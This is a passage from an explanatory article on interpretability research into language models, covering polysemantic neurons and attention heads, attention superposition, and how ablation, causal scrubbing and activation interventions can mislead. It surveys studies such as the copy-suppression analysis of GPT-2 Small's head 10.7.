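Some directions had a stable meaning. The researchers took 915 common tokens and checked whether each became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, this held for between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. It held in all four datasets for only 1.9% of pairs, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four, but most relationships found in one dataset did not carry over to the others. Testing a proposed meaning on several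 datasets is therefore a much stronger check than reading more examples from the same one.

### Neurons in recent models

Researchers now use language models to write several descriptions of each neuron, whereas earlier methods wrote one. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them into five clusters and asks a language model to describe each cluster. OpenAI had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM described clusters for that neuron about quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

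The method always produces five clusters, so the number of descriptions does not show how many meanings a neuron has. The descriptions also vary in quality. The researchers tested each one by generating text to match it and measuring how often that text activated the neuron more than control text did, where 50% would be chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, the best of a neuron's five descriptions averaged 71%, but the average over all five was only 52%.

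Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let the number of meanings vary. A language model describes a neuron's top examples, splits the descriptions into single conditions and groups similar conditions. In the layers they studied, they found that neurons averaged 4.5 to 5.5 meanings in Llama 3.1 8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

These counts may be too high if "meaning" refers to an unrelated function. For one Llama neuron, the method lists six meanings that all concern programming, including comment marks in Python, plus signs in records of code changes, and unfinished code. The counts may also be too low, because Liu and colleagues used only strongly activating text, which would leave out a weak secondary feature. They also studied only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so their sample would exclude neurons that seldom fire.

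Words with several senses also complicate the measurement of polysemanticity. A neuron that fires for both senses of "bank" may only detect the word, but a measure that compares the meanings of the activating texts may count it as polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that standard scores flag as polysemantic. On inputs with ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs of activating inputs shared a word form and did not reflect truly different concepts. The share could well be lower in ordinary text, but some of the reported polysemanticity evidently comes from shared word forms.

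A polysemantic neuron can still have a clear role in a particular task. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) put 50 questions of the same form to Llama 3.1 8B, each asking for the capital of the state containing a given city. In most of the questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state by scaling one neuron's activation. This is good evidence that the neuron helps turn states into capitals, and such results count against the view that neurons are useless as units of study. But all 50 questions were about state capitals, so the experiment doesn't show what the neuron does on other text.

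### Are weak activations only noise?

A neuron's secondary meanings may hardly matter. If it fires strongly for citations and faintly for Korean text, the faint activations may be leftover interference with no effect on what the model writes. Bricken and colleagues argue similarly that, in a one-layer model, a dictionary feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so interpreting its strong activations correctly matters most. When they weighted the Arabic feature's activations by size, most of the total came from Arabic text, even though only a quarter of the tokens that barely activated it were Arabic.

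The reply is right about the total size of the neuron's contribution to the stream, but the asymmetric pattern shows that this total can be a poor guide to a feature's importance. In that pattern, B's activation is a quarter of A's, but B's output is still fully correct because its output weight is four times as large. Weighting activations by size would make B look unimportant, even though the network depends on this neuron for B's negative values.

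To tell a weak function from noise, a researcher would find natural inputs on which the neuron fires faintly, set its activation to zero on those tokens only, and compare the model's predictions before and after, separately for each kind of text. If predictions get worse on Korean text and hardly change elsewhere, the faint activations were helping the model predict Korean. If predictions stay the same on every kind of text, the activations were probably noise on those inputs. Zeroing the neuron everywhere would be a worse test, because the damage to predictions on citations would dominate the result.

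Haider and Rizwan (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, intervened on specific ranges of a neuron's activation. In the language models they studied, even the neurons most important for a given concept also responded to others, but different concepts tended to activate a neuron at different strengths, with little overlap. Changing only the range associated with one concept affected that concept and damaged others much less than switching off the whole neuron did. This suggests that a neuron's different ranges can have separate effects. However, the researcher must name the concept first, so the method can only test for secondary meanings that someone already suspects.

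Even a carefully targeted test can give a misleading null result. If 27 neurons each carry a small part of the Arabic feature, zeroing any one of them may change almost nothing. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by subtracting the whole Arabic direction from the activations, which made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters both when the direction was strongly active and when it was about half as active. But they could do this only because they had already found the direction with the dictionary.

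## How one attention head comes to do several unrelated jobs

An attention head that works in 64 dimensions can write along up to 64 independent directions, while a neuron has only one. What the head writes depends on the tokens it attends to.

The head that copies names and, on tide tables, promotes line breaks might write its outputs in different directions. When it attends to "Marguerite", it might write along a direction u₁, which makes that name more probable. When it attends to column headings, it might write along u₂, at right angles to u₁, which makes a line break more probable. A later layer that reads only along u₁ picks up the name and nothing from the headings, and no other head is needed to separate the two. For this reason, *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that a head can be polysemantic without superposition, whereas it regards a polysemantic neuron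 as in superposition by definition. A head can also be polysemantic *with* superposition, for instance if it has far more to write than its dimensions can keep separate.

Even when the outputs are cleanly separated, the two jobs can compete for attention. A head turns its scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the weights at each position add up to 1. Suppose a name scores 6, a column heading scores 3 and everything else scores too low to matter. The name receives e⁶/(e⁶ + e³), or about 95% of the attention, and the head attends to headings only when the text contains no name. Luger and colleagues note that heads could use this competition to "attend to A if present, otherwise B". They have so far studied one pair of tokens at a time, which would not reveal such a rule.

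### Three uses of one head in a small model

In 2023, researchers examined head 1.4 (layer 1, head 4) of a transformer with four attention layers and no neurons. They had already seen it attend to the immediately preceding tokens in one part of a prompt and perform induction in another part of the same prompt. In induction, a head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, an induction head attends to "Potter" and makes it more probable as the next token.

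To see what else the head did, the researchers sampled 5,000 prompts of web text and code from the model's training data and collected about 5 million rows of attention. A row is how one position divides its attention among itself and the positions before it. They labelled a row only if simple behaviours they had defined accounted for at least 95% of its attention. The most common label was attention to a few previous tokens, followed by inactivity, in which the head attends to the markers at the start and end of a text. Many rows fitted no label. After line breaks with certain amounts of indentation, about 87% of rows were unlabelled, and the researchers believe that in most of these the head was attending to an earlier line break with deeper indentation.

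They then tested three of the behaviours. For each one, they wrote prompts that resembled code from the training data and had an obvious next token. They ablated the head at one position at a time by making it attend only to the marker at the start of the text, as it does when inactive.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, intact | Correct top prediction, ablated | Mean probability of the correct token |
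|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% | 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to deeper indentation | 50 | 100% | 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to previous tokens | 50 | 100% | 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

Ablating the head at other positions in the same prompts had little effect, so the model needed the head specifically at the positions where it showed each behaviour. For previous tokens, the fall from 100% to 80% understates the damage, because the probability of the correct token fell by more than half.

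This is strong evidence that one head can have several uses that matter to the model's predictions. But the researchers built the prompts around those uses, so the results don't show how much the head contributes to predictions on ordinary text. The model is also very small. A larger one has many more components that might compensate for an ablated head, so the same experiment could well show smaller drops.

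### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

One head is weak evidence of how common this is. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small, spread evenly across 12 layers.

For each layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of all 12 heads joined end to end. Each direction in the resulting dictionary has 12 pieces, one per head. The length of a head's piece, divided by the total length of all 12, is a rough measure of how much the direction depends on that head. For each head, they took the ten directions with the highest share for that head. One researcher then examined the text that activated each direction, the earlier tokens that had contributed, and the next tokens the direction made more probable. From this, the researcher judged whether the ten directions belonged together.

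For 14 heads, all ten directions seemed closely related. Another eight heads had only one or two exceptions, four had directions in exactly two categories, and the remaining 118 had a wider mixture. The paper counts every head except the first 14 as polysemantic, which gives its estimate of at least 90%. If the eight heads with one or two exceptions also count as having one job, the figure falls to 85%.

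Kissane and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound because one unrelated direction is enough to refute the claim that a head has a single job, whereas ten related ones are only weak evidence for it. That description is fair for missed jobs, but the method could also find several jobs where a head has only one. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that a dictionary may contain misleading directions and that the annotator may have overlooked a pattern connecting the ten directions.

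Whether a head counts as polysemantic also depends a good deal on what the annotator considers related. All ten directions for head 5.10 respond to the subject of a text and make words on that subject more probable. The annotator labelled the head polysemantic because some of the subjects were unrelated, although the researchers say one could plausibly call it a general "context" head. Head 8.1 was among the 14 candidates for having a single job, even though its ten directions copy different prepositions, such as "with" and "from".

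Kissane and colleagues tested head 10.2 without the dictionaries, to check that its variety of tasks was not an artifact of them. Judging by its top directions, the head appeared to copy digits (as in "Image 2/8", then "Image 5/8") and also to complete web addresses. They built a synthetic dataset for each task and ablated each head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating head 10.2 increased the loss most on both datasets. This confirms that one head takes part in two quite different tasks, but they did not repeat the check for the other heads they had judged polysemantic.

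Ten directions are also a small sample. The layer-5 dictionary has more than 44,000, or over 3,600 per head on average, although some may never activate. The researchers examined the ten most exclusive to the head, which may not be the ones it uses most often or the ones that affect predictions most. If a head shared a job equally with two others, its share would be only about a third, so the job could easily be missing from the list.

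### Line widths, split years and split words

Luger and colleagues at Anthropic found a particularly clear case in the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model. Earlier research had identified a head that helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. Luger and colleagues examined the head's activity across a broad range of text and found two more behaviours. The model's tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 in two, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second part to the first. It also attends between parts of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

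Different-looking tokens can produce similar activity inside a head, so Luger and colleagues examined that activity as well as the tokens. A head computes a query vector at the attending position and a key vector at each position it could attend to, and the match between the two sets the attention score. The researchers collected pairs of tokens for which the head wrote a large output, then applied principal component analysis to the queries, keys and outputs. The head's three behaviours formed separate clusters in each analysis, and covered most of the examples the researchers browsed.

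Years and long words seem to be separate behaviours, although in both cases the head connects the second part of something to the first. They form separate clusters, and in an analysis of the weights, the features that the head treated most like a given year feature were all about years. Even if they were a single behaviour, measuring line width seems a different job from joining pieces of words.

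The individual examples suggested that the year behaviour covered every year from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues put each year into the same prompt, the head attended strongly only up to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor their analysis of which features drove them had shown any sign of this cutoff. The missing 13 years are only 1.3% of the range, but they probably make up a much larger share of the years mentioned in web text.

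The clustering method is also better at finding common behaviours than rare ones. A behaviour responsible for one pair in 100,000 adds very little variation to the data, so principal component analysis is unlikely to show it. Choosing pairs with large outputs could also exclude a job that the head does weakly. Luger and colleagues use the clusters to suggest hypotheses and warn that the method can miss real distinctions and show unimportant ones. As a more direct test, they propose finding weights for three separate heads that each perform one behaviour and checking that the three together reproduce the original head.

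### One general job or many particular ones?

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked the same model in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, they report that a small group of heads attends to the correct option, partly because a "correct answer" feature is active there. Suppressing this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer. They caution that they label heads by what they do on the prompt under study and do not expect that to be the heads' only role.

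When Luger and colleagues examined one of these answer-selection heads on a broad range of text, none of the examples that activated it most strongly was a multiple-choice question. The head was active, for instance, when the model classified the sentiment of a passage and in a dialogue between two speakers. Each case involved different features, and the feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question never occurred together with the one that marked the relevant sentiment.

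Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one job, although it might look like it has many. In every case they examined, the head found content that the model had marked as relevant and copied it to where the model was about to use it. The queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud, without clusters. They also found that the head's key weights bring the "correct answer" feature close to other features that mark relevant content, even though these features are nearly at right angles in the residual stream. If two features become almost the same key, the head can hardly attend to them differently.

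The researchers are not fully convinced that the head has a single job. They studied only a handful of examples, and "copies relevant content" is too vague to test against every input. That description could fit several different jobs, so I would not rule out that the head does many.

A description loose enough to fit any copying head would also fit one that had several separate copying jobs.

The number of jobs a head has also depends on how finely one divides them. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B, using 102,400 positions from four novels. He sorted attention into 12 operations, mostly by the attended token's position: the previous token, a token two to eight places back, a sentence start and so on. He left out attention to "sinks", tokens such as the start marker that heads attend to when they have nothing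 to contribute. The median head's main operation received only 23% of its remaining attention, and just one head was nearly pure. Oskin then merged the 12 operations into four families, so that a head reading both the previous token and the one before it counted as having one operation instead of two. Under this scheme, 191 heads were nearly pure readers of nearby text.

Splitting a head into separate heads, as Luger and colleagues propose, would not by itself show that its jobs are unrelated. One could presumably split a preposition-copying head into one head for "with" and another for "from", and few people would call those unrelated jobs. The split heads would also behave differently when two uses compete, because the original head has one unit of attention to divide at each position, whereas three heads have three.

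To help anticipate unseen behaviour, a description of a head has to predict cases beyond the ones it was based on. If the answer-selection head has one general job, a good description of that job would cover multiple-choice questions even if the researcher had never seen the head handle one. A description of how the line-width head handles line breaks would not help a researcher predict what it does with years. Even an accurate label can predict badly if it is too broad. The label "induction head" fits two heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 Small, but Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly needs at least two preceding tokens to match, while head 5.5 needs only one. When they altered real examples so that only one token matched, head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

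### A head that attends to the odd one out

Luger and colleagues also studied a head whose behaviour they could predict on invented sentences but only partly explain on real text. Its attention mostly connects places, but also some people and teams. In one test sentence, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. This suggested that the head avoids linking things that belong together, a behaviour the researchers call same-set suppression.

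They generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities and wrongly placed all of them in one country, when one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others, compared with 20% expected by chance. The head's query and key weights explain this result. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the weights have acted on them, the similarity is −0.47, so the head gives those cities low scores. For cities in other countries, the similarity is close to zero.

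The head's behaviour was much less consistent on real text. Some examples had nothing to do with places, and others involved places from one region with no odd one out. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having had a laugh. An earlier head had written Zambian features at the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, as same-set suppression would predict. Substituting each of 51 other African countries gave a median of 0.27.

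The head's second, seemingly senseless behaviour was therefore at least partly the known one. A head responds to the features at a position, and earlier layers may have put features there that are unrelated to the word, so a researcher who counts jobs by looking at tokens could count too many. But this explains only one passage. Luger and colleagues think they have isolated part of what the head does with places and do not claim to know the rest.

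### When several heads share a job

Several heads may also each do part of a single job, so that researchers can't identify the job by studying any one head alone. They call this attention superposition.

An attention head could in principle do several unrelated jobs because later layers receive only the sum of the heads' outputs. If one head writes u₁ + c and another writes u₂ − c, the c terms cancel and later layers receive u₁ + u₂, even though neither head writes u₁ or u₂ alone. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* studied this in small transformers trained on sequences made from several independent processes. The researchers knew exactly what the network had to compute for each process. They found that some heads specialised in one process, others combined to handle one, and others contributed to several. A head could look uninterpretable on its own even though the heads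 together carried out a precise computation.

Heads can also divide work by attending to different tokens. In the toy models of *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition*, two heads learn opposite preferences, so when tokens A and B are both present, one head attends to A and the other to B, and both tokens are read. Whether a head attends to B therefore depends on whether A is present, which would be hard to explain by studying that head alone.

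The evidence from language models is less direct. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used 100,000 features to imitate an attention layer, and each feature could use its own mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the imitation usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and more of the features connected seemingly unrelated tokens. They called this a "moderate update" towards attention superposition and asked readers to treat the work as preliminary. Features that can mix heads also have more freedom to fit the data, which may explain some of their advantage.

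In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced attention layers with thousands of simpler heads, only a few of which are active at a time. About a quarter of the learned heads corresponded to a mixture of several original heads. One of these performs induction for the word "you" and draws almost equally on two heads of Pythia-160M, a small language model. But both of those original heads perform induction, so someone studying either one might well have found the behaviour.

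Luger and colleagues are stricter and want a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head and becomes clear only when one looks at several together. In May 2026 they suspected that such cases exist but had no confirmed example in a real large language model. They would also like to find an attention counterpart of the Hebrew feature, hidden in the weak activity of many heads that each seem to do something else when strongly active.

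*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), published five months later, states with more confidence that heads share work. It splits a model's weights into small parts and finds that the interpretable parts of an attention layer usually span several heads. One of the three behaviours it examines is attention to the previous token. The finding is good evidence that a single head is often too small a unit. It may not meet the stricter standard, because several heads could share previous-token attention and each still be recognisable as attending to the previous token.

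### Common jobs and rare ones

Most of these heads have several *common* jobs. Attending to previous tokens was the most frequent behaviour of head 1.4, and years, long words and line breaks turn up throughout ordinary text. A researcher who studies one narrow task can miss such jobs, but a broad sample of text soon reveals them. None of these studies demonstrates a head that combines a common job with a very rare one, such as handling names almost everywhere and tide tables on one token in 100,000. The rare job would be harder to find.

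They were also unlikely to find one. A behaviour with that frequency would account for about 50 of the 5 million rows for head 1.4, probably among the unlabelled ones. It would be expected only about once in Oskin's 102,400 positions, and those come from novels, which contain few tide tables. Kissane and colleagues' ranking does not favour frequent features, since it uses the dictionary's weights and ignores how often a direction is active. But it would show the rare job only if the dictionary had learned a direction for it and that direction was among the head's top ten.

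The closest thing to a documented case comes from GPT-2 Small. Earlier researchers had identified the heads that help the model complete sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. After "John and Mary went shopping, and John gave the milk to", for example, the next word should be "Mary". The researchers who ran the survey remarked in an informal account that some of these heads showed no sign of this role among their top ten directions, plausibly because it was not their main task. Multiple-choice questions were likewise absent from the answer-selection head's strongest examples. Researchers knew about both uses only because they had started with prompts that required them. (The copy-suppression head in GPT-2 Small is unusual in that researchers studied it across the model's whole training distribution.) A survey can miss other uses in the same way, and nobody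 will notice if nobody has thought to write a prompt that requires them.

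## What replacement experiments test and what they leave out

A researcher who thinks an attention head copies names can test the idea by replacing the head with something that only copies names. If the model behaves as before, the head's other behaviour apparently made no difference. This replacement experiment is a stricter test than reading top examples, because it also checks whether what the description leaves out matters. But it covers only the inputs she runs, and the result depends on what she substitutes for the part she removes.

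### Zero, the mean, or a value from another input

Suppose a head adds 6 to one direction of the residual stream when a text is in the past tense and 4 when it is in the present. The two tenses are equally common. A researcher wants to know whether some task depends on this head.

Zero ablation sets the head's output to 0. This removes the information about tense, but it also removes a constant 5 that later layers have always received and may depend on, so a large rise in loss would not show that tense matters. Mean ablation sets the output to 5, which keeps the constant, but the head never produces that value itself. Resampling ablation uses the head's output on another randomly chosen input. Later layers still receive 4 or 6, but the number no longer depends on the tense of the text.

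*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) argues for resampling. When researchers say that a component doesn't matter for a task, they usually mean that its activation holds no information about the current input that the task needs, not that the model would work equally well without the component. Zero and mean ablation can also distort results in arbitrary ways. For example, if a model gives larger answers when a component is set to its mean, mean ablation will make the component look useful on inputs where the model guesses too high and harmful where it guesses too low.

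Resampling has a drawback too. In the example, it gives later layers the wrong tense half the time, whereas mean ablation gives them no tense, so the loss may rise by more than it would if the head's information were only removed.

### Causal scrubbing

Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research built resampling into a general algorithm called causal scrubbing. The researcher draws one graph of the model's computation and another of what she thinks the model computes, then states which parts correspond.

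Suppose a small model receives three numbers and has to report whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher thinks part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, and part D combines the results. She thinks part C and the third number are irrelevant.

If she is right, many substitutions should make no difference. When the model processes (5, 6, 7), she can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. She can replace C's activation with its value on any input at all. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these substitutions as the hypothesis allows:

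1. Draw an input from the dataset and start at the model's output.
2. For each important part that feeds into the output, draw another input on which that part should represent the same thing, and compute the part from that input. Do the same for the parts that feed into it, and so on back to the input.
3. Take the irrelevant parts from randomly drawn inputs.
4. Compute the output from this patchwork, then average the loss over many draws and compare it with the intact model's.

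If the two losses differ, something in the hypothesis is wrong. If they agree, the hypothesis has passed the test, but a different hypothesis might pass it too.

For the name-copying head, the hypothesis might be that the head's output matters only through the name it copies. If the head copies "Marguerite" in a passage, the algorithm can substitute its output from another passage where it copies "Marguerite", and if there is no name to copy, from any other passage without one. On a tide table, where the head makes a line break more likely, the algorithm could therefore substitute the head's output from a recipe.

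Suppose this raises the loss by 2 nats on each token where the head would have shown its tide-table behaviour. A test on 10,000 tokens of web text will probably include no such token, so the hypothesis passes. In the harbour office's archive, where the behaviour occurs on one token in fifty, the average loss rises by about 0.04 nats, and the largest increases are all in tide tables. A causal scrubbing hypothesis is formally a claim about the average of some quantity over a stated dataset, so passing on one dataset does not guarantee passing on another.

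### A head that suppresses copying

The best-known attempt to explain everything a single head does is *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024), which studies head 10.7 of GPT-2 Small. Earlier studies of narrow tasks had found heads that made the right answer less probable, and it was hard to see why. The paper gives an explanation that also holds on ordinary web text.

When GPT-2 Small is given the text "All's fair in love and", its earlier layers predict "love" again, because the word is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more probable. McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. Copy suppression also explains two behaviours that had seemed specific to particular tasks. In sentences about John and Mary, the head lowers the score of the correct name, and in repeated sequences it lowers the score of the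 token that an induction head predicts. In both cases, head 10.7 is suppressing a token that an earlier head copied.

To see what the head does when it is most useful, the researchers mean-ablated it on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data. They took the 5% of predictions on which the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In a sample of these, 80% met three conditions for copy suppression:

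- A token from earlier in the text was among the ten that the model considered most probable just before the head.
- It was one of the two tokens that the head attended to most.
- It was among the ten tokens whose scores the head lowered most.

In one example, a passage about the passwords of Adobe users, the head suppressed a repetition of "Adobe" where the next word was "passwords".

McDougall and colleagues also examined the weights, which doesn't require a sample of text. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated what the head would write if it attended only to that token. In 84.7% of cases, that token was among the ten the head would suppress most. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the". They then calculated where the head would attend if earlier layers were predicting one particular token. In 95.7% of cases, it would attend most to that same token.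 The match was much weaker when they used the current token instead of the predicted one, so the head does not simply attend to copies of the current token.

This evidence covers rare tokens as well as common ones. But the calculation assumes that each position holds information about a single token, when in practice it also holds information about the surrounding text. The calculation would therefore miss any function that depends on the surrounding text, such as recognising that a word is a column heading.

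### Deleting everything except copy suppression

McDougall and colleagues then deleted everything else the head does. At each position, they ranked the earlier tokens by how strongly the model was predicting them as the next token. They retained the top 5%'s contributions to the head's output and replaced the rest with their mean. From each retained contribution, they kept only the component along the direction that sets that token's score, and only if it lowered the score.

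They compared the model's predictions before and after using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ p log(p/p′), where p is the probability that the intact model gives to a token and p′ the probability after the ablation. It is zero if the predictions are identical and positive otherwise. As a baseline, they mean-ablated the head's whole direct effect on the output:

effect explained = 1 − (mean KL when only copy suppression remains / mean KL under mean ablation)

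The result was 76.9%. The researchers also sorted predictions into 100 equal groups by how much mean ablation changed them. In the group with the largest changes, copy suppression explained 88.1%.

These figures are impressive for such a severe ablation, and head 10.7's 76.9% was the highest score among the heads tested in the last three layers. But the same kind of ablation preserved more than half of the effect for many of the other heads, so some of head 10.7's score evidently reflects what the ablation would leave intact in a head with a different function.

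The measure also covers only the head's direct effect on the output. Most of head 10.7's effect on the loss is direct, so this is reasonable for describing its main role. But if the head had a rare function that worked by changing what a later layer does, removing that function would not lower the score.

McDougall and colleagues also found heads that do copy suppression in Pythia models with up to about 6 billion parameters, and weaker ones in Llama 2. They did not work out the mechanism in these models in the same detail.

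### What could the other 23.1% be?

The unexplained part could be a rare second function, or "copy suppression" could be an inexact description of the main one. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation.

The ablation's two restrictions can be applied separately. Restricting only which tokens contribute preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1%. Nearly all of the head's effect therefore comes from attending to tokens the model was already predicting, as copy suppression requires. Most of the shortfall comes from deleting other things the head writes when it attends to those tokens.

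Some of this is suppression of related words, such as "prison" after "prisons". In 42% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten most suppressed but was not the most suppressed. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was closely related to it, such as another form of the same word or a capitalized version. The ablation keeps only the suppression of the exact token, so it removes part of this effect.

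McDougall and colleagues also have only a partial account of when the head attends to a token. In a stricter test, they left its outputs alone and recalculated its attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each token. This preserved 25% of the effect. Allowing for related words and fitting two adjustable numbers for every token raised this to 61%. In 57 of 6,000 predictions, the result still differed from the intact model's by a KL divergence of at least 0.1. In 39 of these, the head attended most to a capitalised word, far more often than expected from ordinary text. They conclude that their approximation failed to recognise cases of copy suppression, and that the head was probably not doing something entirely different.

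That is a good explanation for most of the 23.1%, but the head could also have many rare jobs. If the head's average effect were 0.01 nats, a job that changed one prediction in 100,000 by 1 nat would account for only 0.1% of that average. The unexplained part could contain more than 200 such jobs. The 88.1% is also compatible with them, because each would account for only about one in a thousand of the predictions in the top group.

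### Errors that cancel

Causal scrubbing compares average losses, and an average can stay the same while the things that produce it change. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the score of the correct token, an inhibiting head subtracts 3 and other components add 3, for a total of 10. A hypothesis that includes only the induction head also predicts 10. Chan and colleagues do not expect contributions to cancel exactly very often, but a researcher might keep adding helpful components to her hypothesis until the total matches.

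Head 10.7 shows how much cancellation can inflate a score. The head made predictions worse almost as often as it made them better. When McDougall and colleagues measured loss instead of KL divergence, copy suppression accounted for 82% of the head's net effect. It accounted for only 45% when they used the absolute change in loss on each prediction, so that better predictions could not offset worse ones.

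Superposition raises a particular problem for tests based on averages. Chan and colleagues consider a neuron that receives two features, x₁ and x₂, and has to help compute a weighted sum of their squares. Leaving out a constant, its output is

(cx₁ + dx₂)² = c²x₁² + d²x₂² + 2cdx₁x₂

The two squares are useful, and the last term is interference. If a researcher proposes that the interference is noise, causal scrubbing replaces it with the interference from a randomly chosen input. The average loss hardly changes, because the interference is as large on average as before. But the errors now fall on different inputs, so an input containing both features may lose its error and an input containing neither may gain one.

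Chan and colleagues regard this as the correct result, since the hypothesis does explain how the model reaches its average loss. The test is much less useful to someone who wants to know which inputs the model gets wrong, because it scrambles that information.

The researcher could also write the interference as cdx₁x₂ + cdx₁x₂ and draw the two halves from different inputs. This sum is algebraically equal to 2cdx₁x₂, but with two independent draws it has half the variance. The scrubbed model then performs better than the real one, so she could leave out something useful elsewhere without raising the average loss.

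A false hypothesis can even supply answers that the model cannot compute. In another of Chan and colleagues' examples, a model is asked for the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model cannot compute. In easy rounds, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. The model's best policy is to guess in easy rounds and answer "I don't know" in hard ones, which averages 0.25 points per round if the two kinds are equally common.

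Suppose a researcher wrongly claims that the model gives the correct answer in hard rounds. Causal scrubbing will then treat a hard round whose answer is 1 as equivalent to an easy round in which the model guesses 1. Half the substitutions in hard rounds will bring in a correct guess, worth 10 points, which raises the average score to about 2.6. A score that far above the model's own would look suspicious, but a smaller gain could offset an omission elsewhere.

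### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can also have little effect because other components take over, which researchers call self-repair. In the sentences about John and Mary, three of GPT-2 Small's heads do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. McDougall and colleagues ablated all three and measured how much more each later component then contributed to the correct answer.

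Head 10.7 and another copy-suppressing head, 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total increase, because they had little left to suppress once the three heads stopped predicting the name. Other heads, called backup heads, normally attend less to a name that an earlier head has already copied. After the ablation, they attended to it more and copied it themselves. The researchers do not fully understand what makes the backup heads attend less to a copied name. The direction that sets the name's score seems to have little effect on them.

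Self-repair makes a component look less important than it is. Suppose another head promotes line breaks in tide tables whenever the name-copying head doesn't. Replacing the name-copying head with one that only copies names would then change very little, even if the researcher tested only on tide tables.

The choice of ablation can change the result. Chan and colleagues imagine a model trained with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The model normally relies on one component and uses a backup only when that component is switched off. Zero ablation would activate the backup, so the main component would look useless. Resampling would leave the backup off, because the main component would still appear to be working, so the loss would rise.

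Ablating only some of a component's effects can also create problems that the intact model does not have. McDougall and colleagues blocked head 10.7's influence on later components but left its direct effect on the output in place. Head 11.10 then suppressed tokens that head 10.7 had already suppressed. This double suppression caused about half of the rise in loss, so only part of the rise can reflect useful work that head 10.7 does through later layers.

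### Activations the model never produces

Blocking one path but not another puts the model in a state that no text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often experiments produce such states and when it matters.

Replacing parts of an activation with natural values can still produce an unnatural activation. Suppose a model's activations fill a disc of radius 1, so that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods of altering activations in real language models, including replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

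The difference is often harmless, for example when it doesn't affect later layers. But it can activate a part of the network that natural inputs don't. Grant and colleagues built a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three ReLU units is positive. They then tried to make the network assign class B inputs to class A by adding the difference between the two classes' average activations, a common technique.

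| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first type | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second type | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either type | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first type, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second type, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The change makes the network choose class A for both types of class B input. For the first type, the decision depends entirely on unit 3, which is never active on a natural input of either class. When Grant and colleagues moved the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations, the network no longer chose class A. A researcher who looked only at the output of the original change would miss this and conclude that she had found what makes the network choose class A.

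Such effects can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces class A in one context, where nothing looks wrong, and a third class, C, in another. With natural activations, the contextual signal would have been too weak to produce class C.

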